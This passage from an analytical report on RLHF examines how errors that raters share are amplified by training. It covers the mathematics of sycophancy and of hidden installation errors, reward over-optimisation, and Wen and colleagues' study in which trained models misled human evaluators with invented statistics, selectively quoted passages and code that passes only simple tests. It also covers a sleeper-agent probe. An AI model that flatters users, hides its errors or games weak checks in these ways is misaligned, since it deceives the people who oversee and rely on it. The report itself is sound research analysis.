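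These figures are illustrative, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say. Nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters or shown that strain changes their rankings. But the arithmetic is sound and applies to any influence that many raters share, such as fatigue, a vendor's quota or a badly worded guideline. Evaluators from a second vendor might not share the bad week, so comparing the two groups would be a cheap way to look for its effect.

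### When approval is the goal

All of this assumes that ratings can be wrong, which seems false for much of what language models do. If readers enjoy a story, it makes little sense to say they were mistaken and the story was really dull. In such cases, approval may be what developers want, and it may be right both to train on it and to evaluate by it.

In the formula, "truth" stands for whatever the rating is supposed to track. For a chatbot's tone, that could be the average reaction of the people who will use it. A representative sample of those people then has b = 0 by definition, and adding raters brings the error as close to zero as desired. A pool of unrepresentative contractors may still be biased, but a developer can remove that bias by recruiting differently, without finding more expert raters. For a drug dose, even a representative sample of laypeople lacks the expertise to rate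 it.

The objection therefore succeeds for some tasks, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) helps identify which ones by distinguishing three roles that raters can play. Under extension, raters apply the developers' own judgment to cases the developers have no time for, and the developers may overrule them. Under evidence, raters help establish facts about the world or about what a community thinks. Under authority, raters help decide how the system should behave because they represent the public, much as a legislature does. The table below lists the tasks Coyne considers typical of each role, and its last column adds what each role implies about mistakes that trainers and evaluators share.

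| Task | Role that Coyne recommends | Can the whole pool be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an excited or a neutral tone | Extension, perhaps with evidence about customers' tastes | Only about what the developers or customers want |
| Deciding whether reproducing offensive song lyrics is offensive | Evidence about community standards | Only if the pool does not resemble the community |
| Deciding whether to take a stance on a political controversy or decline | Authority | Not in the ordinary sense, if the pool is representative |
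| Checking a medication dose | Evidence about facts | Yes |

The roles also determine which quality checks make sense. Coyne argues that developers should not expect raters who speak for a diverse public to agree, and that removing dissenters would defeat the purpose. When raters judge facts, Coyne treats agreement as a reasonable check because it suggests that they are converging on a real standard. That inference holds only if their errors are largely independent. Five independent raters who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority 84% of the time. In the earlier example of a hesitant right answer against a confident wrong one, each rater chose correctly only 35% of the time. A majority of five would then be right 24% of the time, less often than a single rater.

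Coyne classifies InstructGPT as mainly extension, because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. On style, then, raters have done their job if they choose what the researchers would have chosen. This doesn't excuse factual errors, because the researchers presumably wanted true answers and would have overruled a rater who approved a false one.

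Other developers gave raters more freedom. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic mostly let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It did not focus on honesty, because it thought techniques other than pure human feedback might be better at teaching it.

Approval can also be a poor measure of what people want. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. They argue that developers should treat a response as a preference only if it is reasonably stable, meaning that the person would answer much the same way next month or if the question were reworded. In two datasets of human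 ratings they analyzed, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The mean rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

Those numbers show that the verdict depends heavily on which annotators the developers keep. The remaining annotators aren't necessarily closer to what people really think, since the inconsistent ones may also have different opinions. Consistency checks also miss differences in interpretation. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every check, even if a colleague takes it to mean "kind". Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ordinary comparisons, where one response is clearly better, do reflect real preferences.

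Using the same kind of rater for training and evaluation is not a problem when three conditions hold: people's reactions are the only standard for the output, the raters resemble the people whose reactions count, and those reactions are stable enough to be worth following. Jokes, greetings, the warmth of a reply and the choice between two accurate summaries can all meet these conditions. Medical advice, legal summaries and code cannot, because a user who is pleased with them today may find out next month that they were wrong.

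Helpfulness depends on both the reader's opinion and the facts. Readers can judge whether an explanation is clear, but whether it solved their problem depends partly on whether it was true. InstructGPT's raters judged answers to other people's requests, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. Coyne proposes collecting separate judgments for separate qualities and choosing suitable raters for each, such as ordinary users for tone and pharmacists for doses. This costs more, and someone must still decide how much a pleasant tone counts against a wrong dose. When developers collect one overall preference instead, each rater makes that trade-off without recording it, including raters who never noticed that the dose was wrong.

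## How training amplifies the mistakes raters share

If raters give too much credit to one kind of wrong answer, they overrate a model even before training. The third premise of the argument is that training increases this error, because it makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that don't deserve their scores. Much of this premise is mathematical and can be checked without human raters.

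### Which outputs become more common

Shapira and colleagues start from the ideal policy that Lambert derives, which for a given prompt is

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(β · r(y))

Here π_base(y) is the probability of output y before training, r(y) is its reward, ∝ means "proportional to", and β measures how hard the developers optimise. β is the reciprocal of the penalty strength in the InstructGPT formula, so a penalty strength of 0.5 corresponds to β = 2.

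Now pick any feature that an output either has or lacks, such as agreeing with the user or citing an invented statistic. Let g be 1 for outputs that have it and 0 for the rest. The theorem is

share after training − share before = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

where the covariance is over the base model's outputs and Z is the average of exp(βr) over them. The proof takes two lines. The share after training is the average of g · exp(βr) divided by Z, and subtracting the old share leaves the covariance. Since Z is always positive, the feature spreads exactly when it covaries with exp(βr) under the base model, which means that outputs with the feature have a higher average exp(βr) than outputs without it. The truth of the outputs appears nowhere in this condition, and the feature could just as well be "is correct".

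### An example with three kinds of answer

Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are correct, 40% are plainly wrong and 20% are convincingly wrong, and that these earn rewards of 1, 0 and 1.2 respectively. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap of 0.2 means that raters prefer a convincing error to a correct answer only about 55% of the time. When asked whether an answer is right, they say yes for 90% of the correct answers, 90% of the convincingly wrong ones and 10% of the plainly wrong ones.

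At β = 2, exp(βr) is 7.39 for correct answers, 1 for plainly wrong ones and 11.02 for convincing errors. Multiplying by the starting shares gives 2.96, 0.40 and 2.20, which add up to Z = 5.56. Dividing by that total gives the new shares of 53%, 7% and 40%. The same steps at other values of β give this table:

| β | Correct | Plainly wrong | Convincingly wrong | Approval | False positive rate | Evaluation error rate |
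|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 40% | 40% | 20% | 58% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 53% | 7% | 40% | 84% | 78% | 42% |
| 4 | 47% | 1% | 52% | 89% | 89% | 52% |
| 10 | 21% | almost 0 | 79% | 90% | 90% | 73% |

At β = 2, correctness is 13 percentage points higher than before training, but approval is 26 points higher. Raters now accept 78% of wrong answers, up from 37%. So training can raise correctness and still make the remaining errors harder for raters to catch.

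As the optimisation strength β increases, approval rises throughout, but correctness peaks at about β = 1.9 and drops below its starting value at about β = 5.5. The covariance condition explains the reversal. At β = 2, correct answers have a weight of 7.39 against an average of 5.56, so they are more common than at the start. At β = 10, their weight is about 22,000 against an average of about 41,000, so they are less common than at the start and convincing errors have displaced them.

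When optimisation is weak (small β), exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so a feature spreads if outputs that have it earn a higher mean reward than outputs that lack it. In the example, correct answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0.4, so weak optimisation makes correct answers more common. Comparing mean rewards can mislead developers who then optimise harder, because at large β a few very high scores dominate the average of exp(βr).

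The reversal can also go the other way, as Shapira and colleagues show with a case like this one. Suppose answers that agree with a mistaken user always score 1, while answers that correct the user score 3 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Agreement has the higher mean score, 1 against 0.3, and becomes more common at β = 0.5. At β = 1, the rare high-scoring corrections outweigh that advantage, and agreement becomes less common.

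Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy, by sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-N). This changes a feature's share by N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the fraction of the base model's outputs that score no higher than a given output. With N = 4, an output at the 90th percentile of scores appears 2.9 times as often as before, and one at the median appears half as often.

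Only the ranking counts here, so a convincing error that scores 0.2 above a correct answer does as much damage as one that scores 20 above it. In the example, the highest-scoring answer is correct 48% of the time when chosen from two answers, 38% when chosen from four, and 3% when chosen from sixteen.

### How a lean among raters enters the reward

The example took its rewards as given, but in practice a reward model learns them from comparisons between answers. Shapira and colleagues work out which property of those comparisons determines whether optimisation increases sycophancy. They divide answers into those that agree with a user's false belief and those that correct it. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can make the reward favour either group. For each such pair, they take the probability p that raters choose the agreeing answer, convert it to log-odds,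 log(p / (1 − p)), and average the results over all such pairs. If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, this average equals the mean reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. A positive average then means that weak optimisation increases sycophancy.

Because the average is over log-odds, the strength of a preference matters as well as its direction. If raters favour the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten and reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, and the learned reward is slightly higher for correction. A few cases where raters almost unanimously reject flattery can therefore offset many where they mildly prefer it. There is no such offset when raters never strongly object to a convincing error.

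Real reward models do not fit the preferences exactly, so the result needs a margin for error. If the probabilities for mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model misses them by two percentage points on average, an average log-odds above 0.22 still guarantees a tilt. A 55–45 lean has log-odds of 0.20, just below that threshold, though it might well produce a tilt anyway.

When raters favor answers that agree with the user, they may be choosing the answer that seems kinder, or they may share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this preference is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they haven't tested this.

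### What reward models do with mistaken users

They did test how often reward models favour agreement. The prompts came from the question-answering part of SycophancyEval, a test set from Sharma and colleagues. In some, the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenges the model's answer and asks if it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 128 responses, half after being told to support the user's stance and half after being told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the responses.

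Responses that agreed with the user had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was similar for the smallest reward model, with about 0.4 billion parameters, and the largest, with 7 billion. On the other 60–70%, responses that corrected the user scored higher, so optimisation should reduce sycophancy there.

This happened when the researchers sorted the prompts by the direction of the tilt and ran best-of-N with a different language model. As N grew, the model agreed with users more often on the first group of prompts and less often on the second. They also compared a Llama 3 model before and after reinforcement learning and found that the later version was more sycophantic overall. This is weaker evidence than the best-of-N test because it involves only one pair of models.

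The 30–40% figure is rough. The two instructions probably changed the style of the responses as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth, so some of the tilt toward agreement may be a preference for encouraging prose. In one of their prompt templates, the user also suggests the correct answer, so favouring agreement there is not a mistake.

### Subtracting the tilt

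Shapira and colleagues propose a correction: subtract a fixed penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. If m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the agreeing answers and m₀ the average over the others, the right penalty is

λ = (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that comes out negative. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the base model, this one stays closest to the ordinary result of training, so it gives up as little as possible of what training achieved.

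The same formula works for the convincing errors in the example. At β = 2, m₁ is 11.02 and m₀ is 4.19, which gives λ = 0.48. Convincing errors stay at 20%, and correct answers rise to 70% instead of 53%. The false positive rate still rises from 37% to 64%, because training removes most of the plainly wrong answers and leaves the convincing ones. Some of the increase in the table therefore comes from this sorting effect, which Wen and colleagues avoid by counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

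The penalty is hard to apply because it is for agreement with false beliefs. A program can often recognise agreement from the text alone, but developers must also know which users are wrong. To penalise convincing errors in general, they would need a detector for the errors their raters miss. Shapira and colleagues warn that any detector will be noisy and that training may exploit its mistakes. They did not try their correction in training, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

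### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater with unlimited time and expertise can still misjudge an output if they can't see some of the relevant facts. This is common when a model takes actions as well as writing text. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT to search the web sees its answer but not the pages it read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters in this position.

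Their main example is an assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log. The assistant can install a package openly, install it with error messages switched off, or skip it. Suppose, for illustration, that the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 to the user, a failure with a visible error −4, a failure with the error hidden −5, and skipping the installation 0. Installing openly is then worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5.

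A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant hides errors. A failed installation with its errors hidden leaves a silent log, and so does a skipped installation. Suppose the rater thinks a silent log means a hidden failure 20% of the time and a skipped package 80% of the time. The rater then values a silent log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1, which is better than a visible error at −4. The rater values hiding errors at 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 and installing openly at 1, so training on the rater's choices teaches the assistant to hide its errors. Training would favor installing openly only if the rater thought a silent log meant a hidden failure more than 80% of the time.

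The general result compares the policy that is really best with the policy that looks best to the rater. A policy's overestimation error is the average amount by which the rater overrates its behaviour, and its underestimation error is the average amount by which the rater underrates it. The policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. Moving from the really best policy to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the overestimation error must rise, the underestimation error must fall, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation, as with the hidden errors. They call the second overjustification, because the policy gives up real value to make its good work visible. An assistant might, for instance, fill the log with details the user doesn't want because the rater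 would otherwise suspect that it had done nothing.

The term "deceptive" here doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive. The theorem describes the result of unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and doesn't show how close ordinary training gets to it. It also assumes that raters don't know how the policy behaves. If a rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how often the assistant hid failures, they would value silence correctly and the gap would disappear.

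If developers knew exactly what raters believe on seeing each log, they could build those beliefs into the reward model to correct for what raters can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where standard training had failed. It found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those to luck. In the fourth, even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs is not enough. A successful run produces the same log whether error messages are shown or hidden, so no comparison can reveal whether the user cares about the difference, and a reward that strongly favours hiding errors fits the data as well as the true one. More raters would not help, since they would all read the same log.

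### When the reward model is wrong and the rater is right

Before these results, most measurements of over-optimisation concerned a different mistake. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) could not afford enough human labels, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

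The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − γd)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − γ log d)

The constants α and γ depend on the size of the proxy, among other things. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2γ) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's formula using data with N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies delayed the decline. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. The KL penalty only had the effect of stopping training early, although this may depend on their settings.

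Part of their explanation covers the effect of random mistakes on a reward model. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, about half of any gain in the proxy score is also a gain in the gold score, and the gold score never falls. The observed decline in the gold score must have another cause, probably that optimisation produces outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

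In this set-up the gold model represents the raters, and there is no separate measure of the truth. When the gold score falls, the simulated rater is giving worse outputs lower scores. The three-answer example has the opposite fault, because its reward matches the raters' preferences perfectly but those preferences are wrong. Correctness rises and falls much as Gao's gold score does, but approval never falls. This mismatch between labels and what people really want is a second source of over-optimisation, and Gao and colleagues call it the main limitation of their work.

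Later studies mostly kept a model in the rater's place. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, summarise them, the same rise and fall appears in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and combining several reward models reduces the problem without removing it. Their own question is how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K they derive a gain of roughly

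√(min(log M, K))

Drifting further than about log M from the starting policy gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. More data helps slowly, since raising the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only about 40%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the data part of this formula closely fitted the best achievable gold scores. It still fitted, though slightly less closely, when Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed about a third of the labels. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

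When a reward model becomes a worse proxy during training, the usual remedy is to collect new comparisons, retrain it, and continue optimizing. If each round covers an equal part of the distance, Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds add γ · d · log k to the final gold score. Repeating the process corrects the reward model's errors about the raters, but not the raters' own errors. In the three-answer example, new comparisons would show the same 55–45 lean. Two rounds at β = 2, with the second starting from the first round's policy, therefore have the same effect as one round at β = 4. Approval rises from 58% to 84% after the first round and 89% after the second, while correctness rises from 40% to 53% and then falls to 47%.

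### When amplification does little harm

The example was chosen to produce a failure, and small changes would prevent it. If the convincing errors had earned 0.9, just below the correct answers, the share of correct answers would reach 65% at β = 2 and 84% at β = 10, and would approach 100% with further optimisation. Convincing errors would still grow from 20% to about 27% before disappearing. The outcome depends mostly on whether the highest-scoring answers are correct, which they usually are when raters can easily recognise a correct answer.

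The effect also depends on the base model, because this kind of training reweights what the model already produces. The change in a yes-or-no feature's share is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share before training, so training has little to amplify when the model almost never makes a certain error. If 98% of answers were correct at the start and 1% were convincing errors, those errors would grow to only 1.5% at β = 2, though stronger optimisation could still raise them to 7% at β = 10. As models improve, the effect should therefore concentrate on questions they still often get wrong, which tend to be the ones raters find hardest to check.

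The mathematics also assumes that training reaches the optimal policy for a single, fixed reward. Real training stops early, mixes several rewards and uses finite data, which may weaken the amplification or add other errors. In 2025, a GPT-4o update made ChatGPT flatter its users, which OpenAI blamed partly on short-term user feedback. That explanation is consistent with amplification but can't separate it from other causes.

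Finally, the example assumes that answers with a high reward also persuade raters. Suppose instead that the reward of 1.2 came from a quirk of the reward model and raters accepted only 10% of those answers, as they do with plain errors. Approval would start at 42%, rise to 52% at β = 2 and fall to 27% at β = 10. Developers who asked raters at that point would see the damage, just as it showed in the scores from Gao's gold model.

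## The experiment in which approval rose and correctness did not

Optimisation hides errors from evaluators only if outputs that score well in training also convince people. Wen and colleagues tested this. They trained small language models with RLHF on tasks with known answers, so they could measure both approval and correctness on the same outputs. People spent about 150 hours judging the models' outputs from before and after training.

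### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). Three to five people with no time limit decided the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four original answers, the right one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose between them and argue for its choice, but only the choice counted towards correctness.

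The programming task came from APPS, a collection of hard algorithmic problems, each with a reference solution and, on average, 34 tests. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected output.

For reading, the researchers first trained Meta's Llama-2-7B to imitate 531 answers and arguments from an earlier study. For programming, they first trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B to imitate 2,148 reference solutions. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with 8,525 reading questions and 2,165 programming problems, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

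### Three training rewards

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, with a different reward each time. The task-specific reward came from a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on answers accompanied by arguments. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) collected those verdicts for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a study of whether people without access to a story can still find the right answer from models' arguments about it.

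The general reward came from a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users type in a prompt, see answers from two models and pick the better one. Developers often use these votes to rank models, so this reward is closer to common practice.

No large set of human verdicts existed for programming, so Wen and colleagues watched their programmers in a pilot study. The programmers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided difficult inputs such as large integers. Based on this habit, the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. They counted a test as simple if many of the starting model's programs passed it.

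The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the programmers' ratings, where 1 means the two move together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. One programmer's ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with another's, and passing the full set of tests had a correlation of 0.49 with the programmers' ratings. Two easy tests therefore predicted a programmer's rating better than correctness did, and almost as well as another programmer's rating did.

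### The people who judged

Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers through Upwork and kept 35. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They also hired 20 programmers, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience, and kept 10. Each candidate first judged ten practice items. The researchers dropped readers with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with every argument, and programmers who cheated or wrote careless tests. The remaining evaluators were probably more careful than ordinary crowdworkers.

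Readers had three minutes per question, with the passage on the screen. At 250 words a minute, they could read about a fifth of an average passage, so they had to search for the relevant part. Programmers had ten minutes and could write test cases and run the code. The interface blocked copying to stop them from pasting programs into ChatGPT. Evaluators did not know which model had produced an output, and no one saw the same question twice.

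The pay rewarded accuracy. A reader earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. A programmer's pay also depended on stated confidence:

| Verdict | Pay |
|---|---|
| Correct, 100% confident | $9 |
| Correct, 75% confident | $4 |
| Unsure | $2 |
| Wrong, 75% confident | $2 |
| Wrong, 100% confident | $1 |

A programmer who thought a program had a 60% chance of being right could expect $5.80 (0.6 × $9 + 0.4 × $1) for approving it with full confidence, $3.20 for approving it with 75% confidence and $2 for answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure", and they warn that the stated confidences are not true probabilities. Confident rejection paid as well as confident approval, so the scheme shouldn't raise approval by itself.

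Wen and colleagues used 250 questions per task. On 200 of them, the starting model and the trained model were both right or both wrong, with the two cases balanced. On the other 50, only one of the models was right. They weighted the verdicts in the two groups differently to estimate approval, correctness and the evaluation error rate over all questions. For example, if the two models had matched on 60% of all questions, each verdict on the 200 would count for 0.3% of the total and each verdict on the 50 for 0.8%. The false positive rate depends only on the questions that both models got wrong, probably about 100 per setup.

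### What changed after training

Correctness barely moved in any of the three setups. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in the ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, put it at about 52% before training and 50% after for the general reading reward, though they also found that training had cut most passages short and could not reproduce the result once they fixed this, a dispute that the next section covers. Approval and the two error measures changed much more:

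| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluation error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two-test reward | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The abstract gives the increase in the false positive rate as "24.1%" for reading and "18.3%" for programming. These are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted wrong answers about 59% more often in reading with the task-specific reward and about 62% more often in programming.

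The approval and error columns also show where the extra approval came from. Accepting one more wrong output raises both approval and the error rate. Accepting one more right output raises approval and lowers the error rate. If correctness stays constant, then

extra wrong outputs accepted = (change in approval + change in error rate) / 2

extra right outputs accepted = (change in approval − change in error rate) / 2

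| Setup | Extra wrong outputs accepted, per 100 outputs | Extra right outputs accepted, per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +11 | −5 |
| Reading, general reward | +8 | +1 |
| Programming, two-test reward | +14 | 0 |

If correctness had risen by two points, one output per 100 would move from the middle column to the last, and wrong outputs would still account for nearly all of the extra approval in programming. In reading with the task-specific reward, approval rose by six points because evaluators approved more wrong answers, even though they approved fewer right ones.

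An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. If about half of the answers were right, evaluators accepted right answers about 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones before training, and wrong answers roughly 17 points more often than right ones after it. Even before training, their error rate of 42.9% was close to chance for a yes-or-no verdict. That fits with how little of the passage they had time to read, which left them to rely heavily on the argument on the screen.

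Some of the differences between setups are noise. Both reading setups started from the same imitation-trained model, but its false positive rate was 41.0% on one sample of questions and 46.7% on the other. With about 100 verdicts before training and 100 after, chance alone would typically shift the measured change in this rate by about 7 points. The increases of 18 to 24 points are much larger than that, but the gap between the increases in reading and programming isn't.

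Evaluators also became more confident about some of their mistakes. On the reading task, they more often approved a wrong answer with 100% confidence after the model was trained. On the programming task, the increase was mainly in wrong programs approved with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suspect that the programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

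### Whether a few raters or less effort explain it

A few gullible evaluators could have caused the increase, so Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rates on the starting model's and the trained model's outputs. The error rate was higher on the trained model's outputs for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reading reward, 76% with the general reading reward and 90% in programming. Paired t-tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. Each p-value is the probability that chance would produce an average increase at least this large if there were no real one. The programming result comes from ten people and is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

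These tests show that other evaluators recruited in the same way would probably be misled too. They provide less evidence about whether another training run would produce a similarly misleading model, because Wen and colleagues compared one trained model with one starting model in each setup.

The records show no sign that evaluators tried less hard on the trained model's outputs, as they might have if fluent answers seemed to need less checking. Readers used the full three minutes for both models, so their timings can't show whether they would have needed longer to judge the trained model's answers. Programmers had up to 600 seconds per program and spent an average of 558 on the trained model's programs and 540 on the starting model's, so most of them were also near the limit. They wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, with more variety.

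### Why the errors became harder to catch

Before training, wrong outputs often had obvious signs of error, such as an argument that contradicted itself, a quotation unrelated to the question, or a program that crashed on the first test. An evaluator with three minutes could use these signs to recognize a wrong output without knowing the right answer. Training removed many of the signs without making the outputs correct.

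The reading model became more consistent. In one case the starting model argued for answer A and then gave reasons that supported B, and the evaluator noticed. The trained model usually argued for one answer throughout. Consistency is good in an argument, but here it removed a useful warning for the evaluators.

Both the starting model and the trained model invented evidence, but the starting model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model's appeared to support its answer. When asked about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator agreed, giving the statistics as a reason. The trained model also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to favour its answer. These were harder to expose because an evaluator who checked the passage would find them. Sometimes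 its argument was a series of plausible steps, one of which did not follow from those before it.

In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, typically three to five, while the starting model's wrong programs usually failed the first test. The evaluators wrote these tests during the study, so the model had not seen them in training. But it had learned from two simple tests, and the evaluators mostly wrote simple tests too.

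Approval can rise a lot even when a program improves only on simple inputs. Suppose a wrong program handles 60% of simple inputs correctly, and an evaluator tries three of them. If the inputs are independent, the program passes all three about 22% of the time (0.6³). If training raises its success rate on simple inputs to 90%, it passes all three about 73% of the time. It may still fail on every large input, and it would then still fail the full test set.

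Some wrong programs were also worse than the ones they replaced. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full tests and the starting model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator approved the trained model's program and rejected the other. On another problem, both programs were wrong, but the trained model's passed more of the tests (44.7% against 34.2%). The correctness measure is all or nothing, so it does not count such partial progress. Some of the extra approval in programming may therefore reflect code that works on more of the ordinary cases. That code is still a risk for someone who needs a program that always works, because a quick check misses the remaining failures.

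The trained model's code was also harder to read. Among the wrong programs, the trained model's had fewer helper functions, which split a program into named parts, and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code. Evaluators who could not follow the logic had to rely on their tests. The two-test reward did not measure readability, so the change was probably a by-product of training. Evaluators often looked first for expressions that obviously fail on edge cases, such as reading the item before the first item in a list, and the trained model wrote fewer of these.

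Wen and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the mechanisms and did not count how often each one misled an evaluator. Only the code readability measures cover the wrong programs as a group.

### A detector that failed

If people can't spot the errors, developers might look for them inside the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a probe, a simple calculation on a model's internal activations, that detected the flawed code of Hubinger's "sleeper agent" model. They recorded the activations for a short exchange in which an assistant denies being a helpful AI and for another in which it confirms that it is one. The difference between the two recordings gives a direction, and activations further along it count as more suspicious.

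The standard score for such detectors is AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 50%, and the probe scored 99.3% on the sleeper agent.

Wen and colleagues replaced the simple direction with a small neural network and searched over its settings, but it still did little better than guessing at telling their trained model's wrong outputs from its right ones. One possible reason is that the trigger puts the sleeper agent into a distinct state in which it writes bad code, while the RLHF model may have no such state and may produce wrong and right programs in much the same way. Wen and colleagues tested only this kind of probe, so other methods might do better.

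### How alike the trainers and evaluators were

The argument about training on approval assumes that evaluators work under the same limits as the people who supplied the training signal. In this experiment the match was loose:

| Setup | Source of the training signal | Limits on that source | Limits on the evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | People in Khan and colleagues' study | No time limit, but no access to the story | Three minutes, with the passage |
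| Reading, general reward | Chatbot Arena users | No training, often about a minute, on prompts of their own | Three minutes, with the passage |
| Programming, two-test reward | An automatic rule modelled on the evaluators' habits | Two simple tests | Ten minutes, with tests of their own |

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges through Pareto, an annotation platform, and kept 21 who agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well. They deliberately did not select for correct answers. The judges read arguments about a story they could not see, along with quotations that a program had checked against the text. They had more time and less information than Wen's readers, and were a different kind of rater in the sense used earlier in this report.

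The trained model still misled Wen's readers, which suggests that the two groups shared a weakness. Judges who can't see the story have to rely on the argument, and readers with three minutes for 3,700 words mostly have to do the same. Khan and colleagues found something similar when they optimised a single model to persuade, by generating several arguments for an assigned answer and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. As the persuader got better at winning, the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, became less accurate. Because the judge was a model and persuasion was the aim, the result shows only that searching for convincing arguments can favour the wrong answer.

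The general reward resembles the evaluation less than the task-specific reward does. It comes from Chatbot Arena users, who voted for the answer they preferred out of two, on all sorts of prompts, and did not judge whether an answer was correct. Even so, the false positive rate rose by 23.5 points with the general reward and 24.1 points with the task-specific one. The two rewards differ in so many ways that we can't tell from these similar increases whether the trainers' time limit matters.

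The training reward matches the human evaluation most closely in the programming task, because it copies how the evaluators checked code. This task therefore shows most clearly that a policy can learn to exploit a shortcut shared by the reward and the evaluators. It is also the least natural setup, since developers rarely build a reward from a pilot study of their evaluators. However, a developer who rewards code for passing a few simple tests could create the same problem unintentionally.

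Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' time or expertise, which they list as a limitation. We therefore can't tell how much of the rise in false positives comes from the time limit, from lack of expertise, or from errors that almost anyone would miss. They also did not compare evaluators like the trainers with evaluators unlike them, which would directly test the second premise. In a related arm, they kept the evaluators' limits but based the reward on the true answers. This raised correctness and misled people much less.

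### Newer models and other human studies

Searches up to October 2026 found no study that repeats this measurement on a newer model by having people judge its outputs before and after RLHF and checking their verdicts against gold labels. Chandna and colleagues re-ran some of the training but not the human evaluation. Several later studies cover parts of the question.

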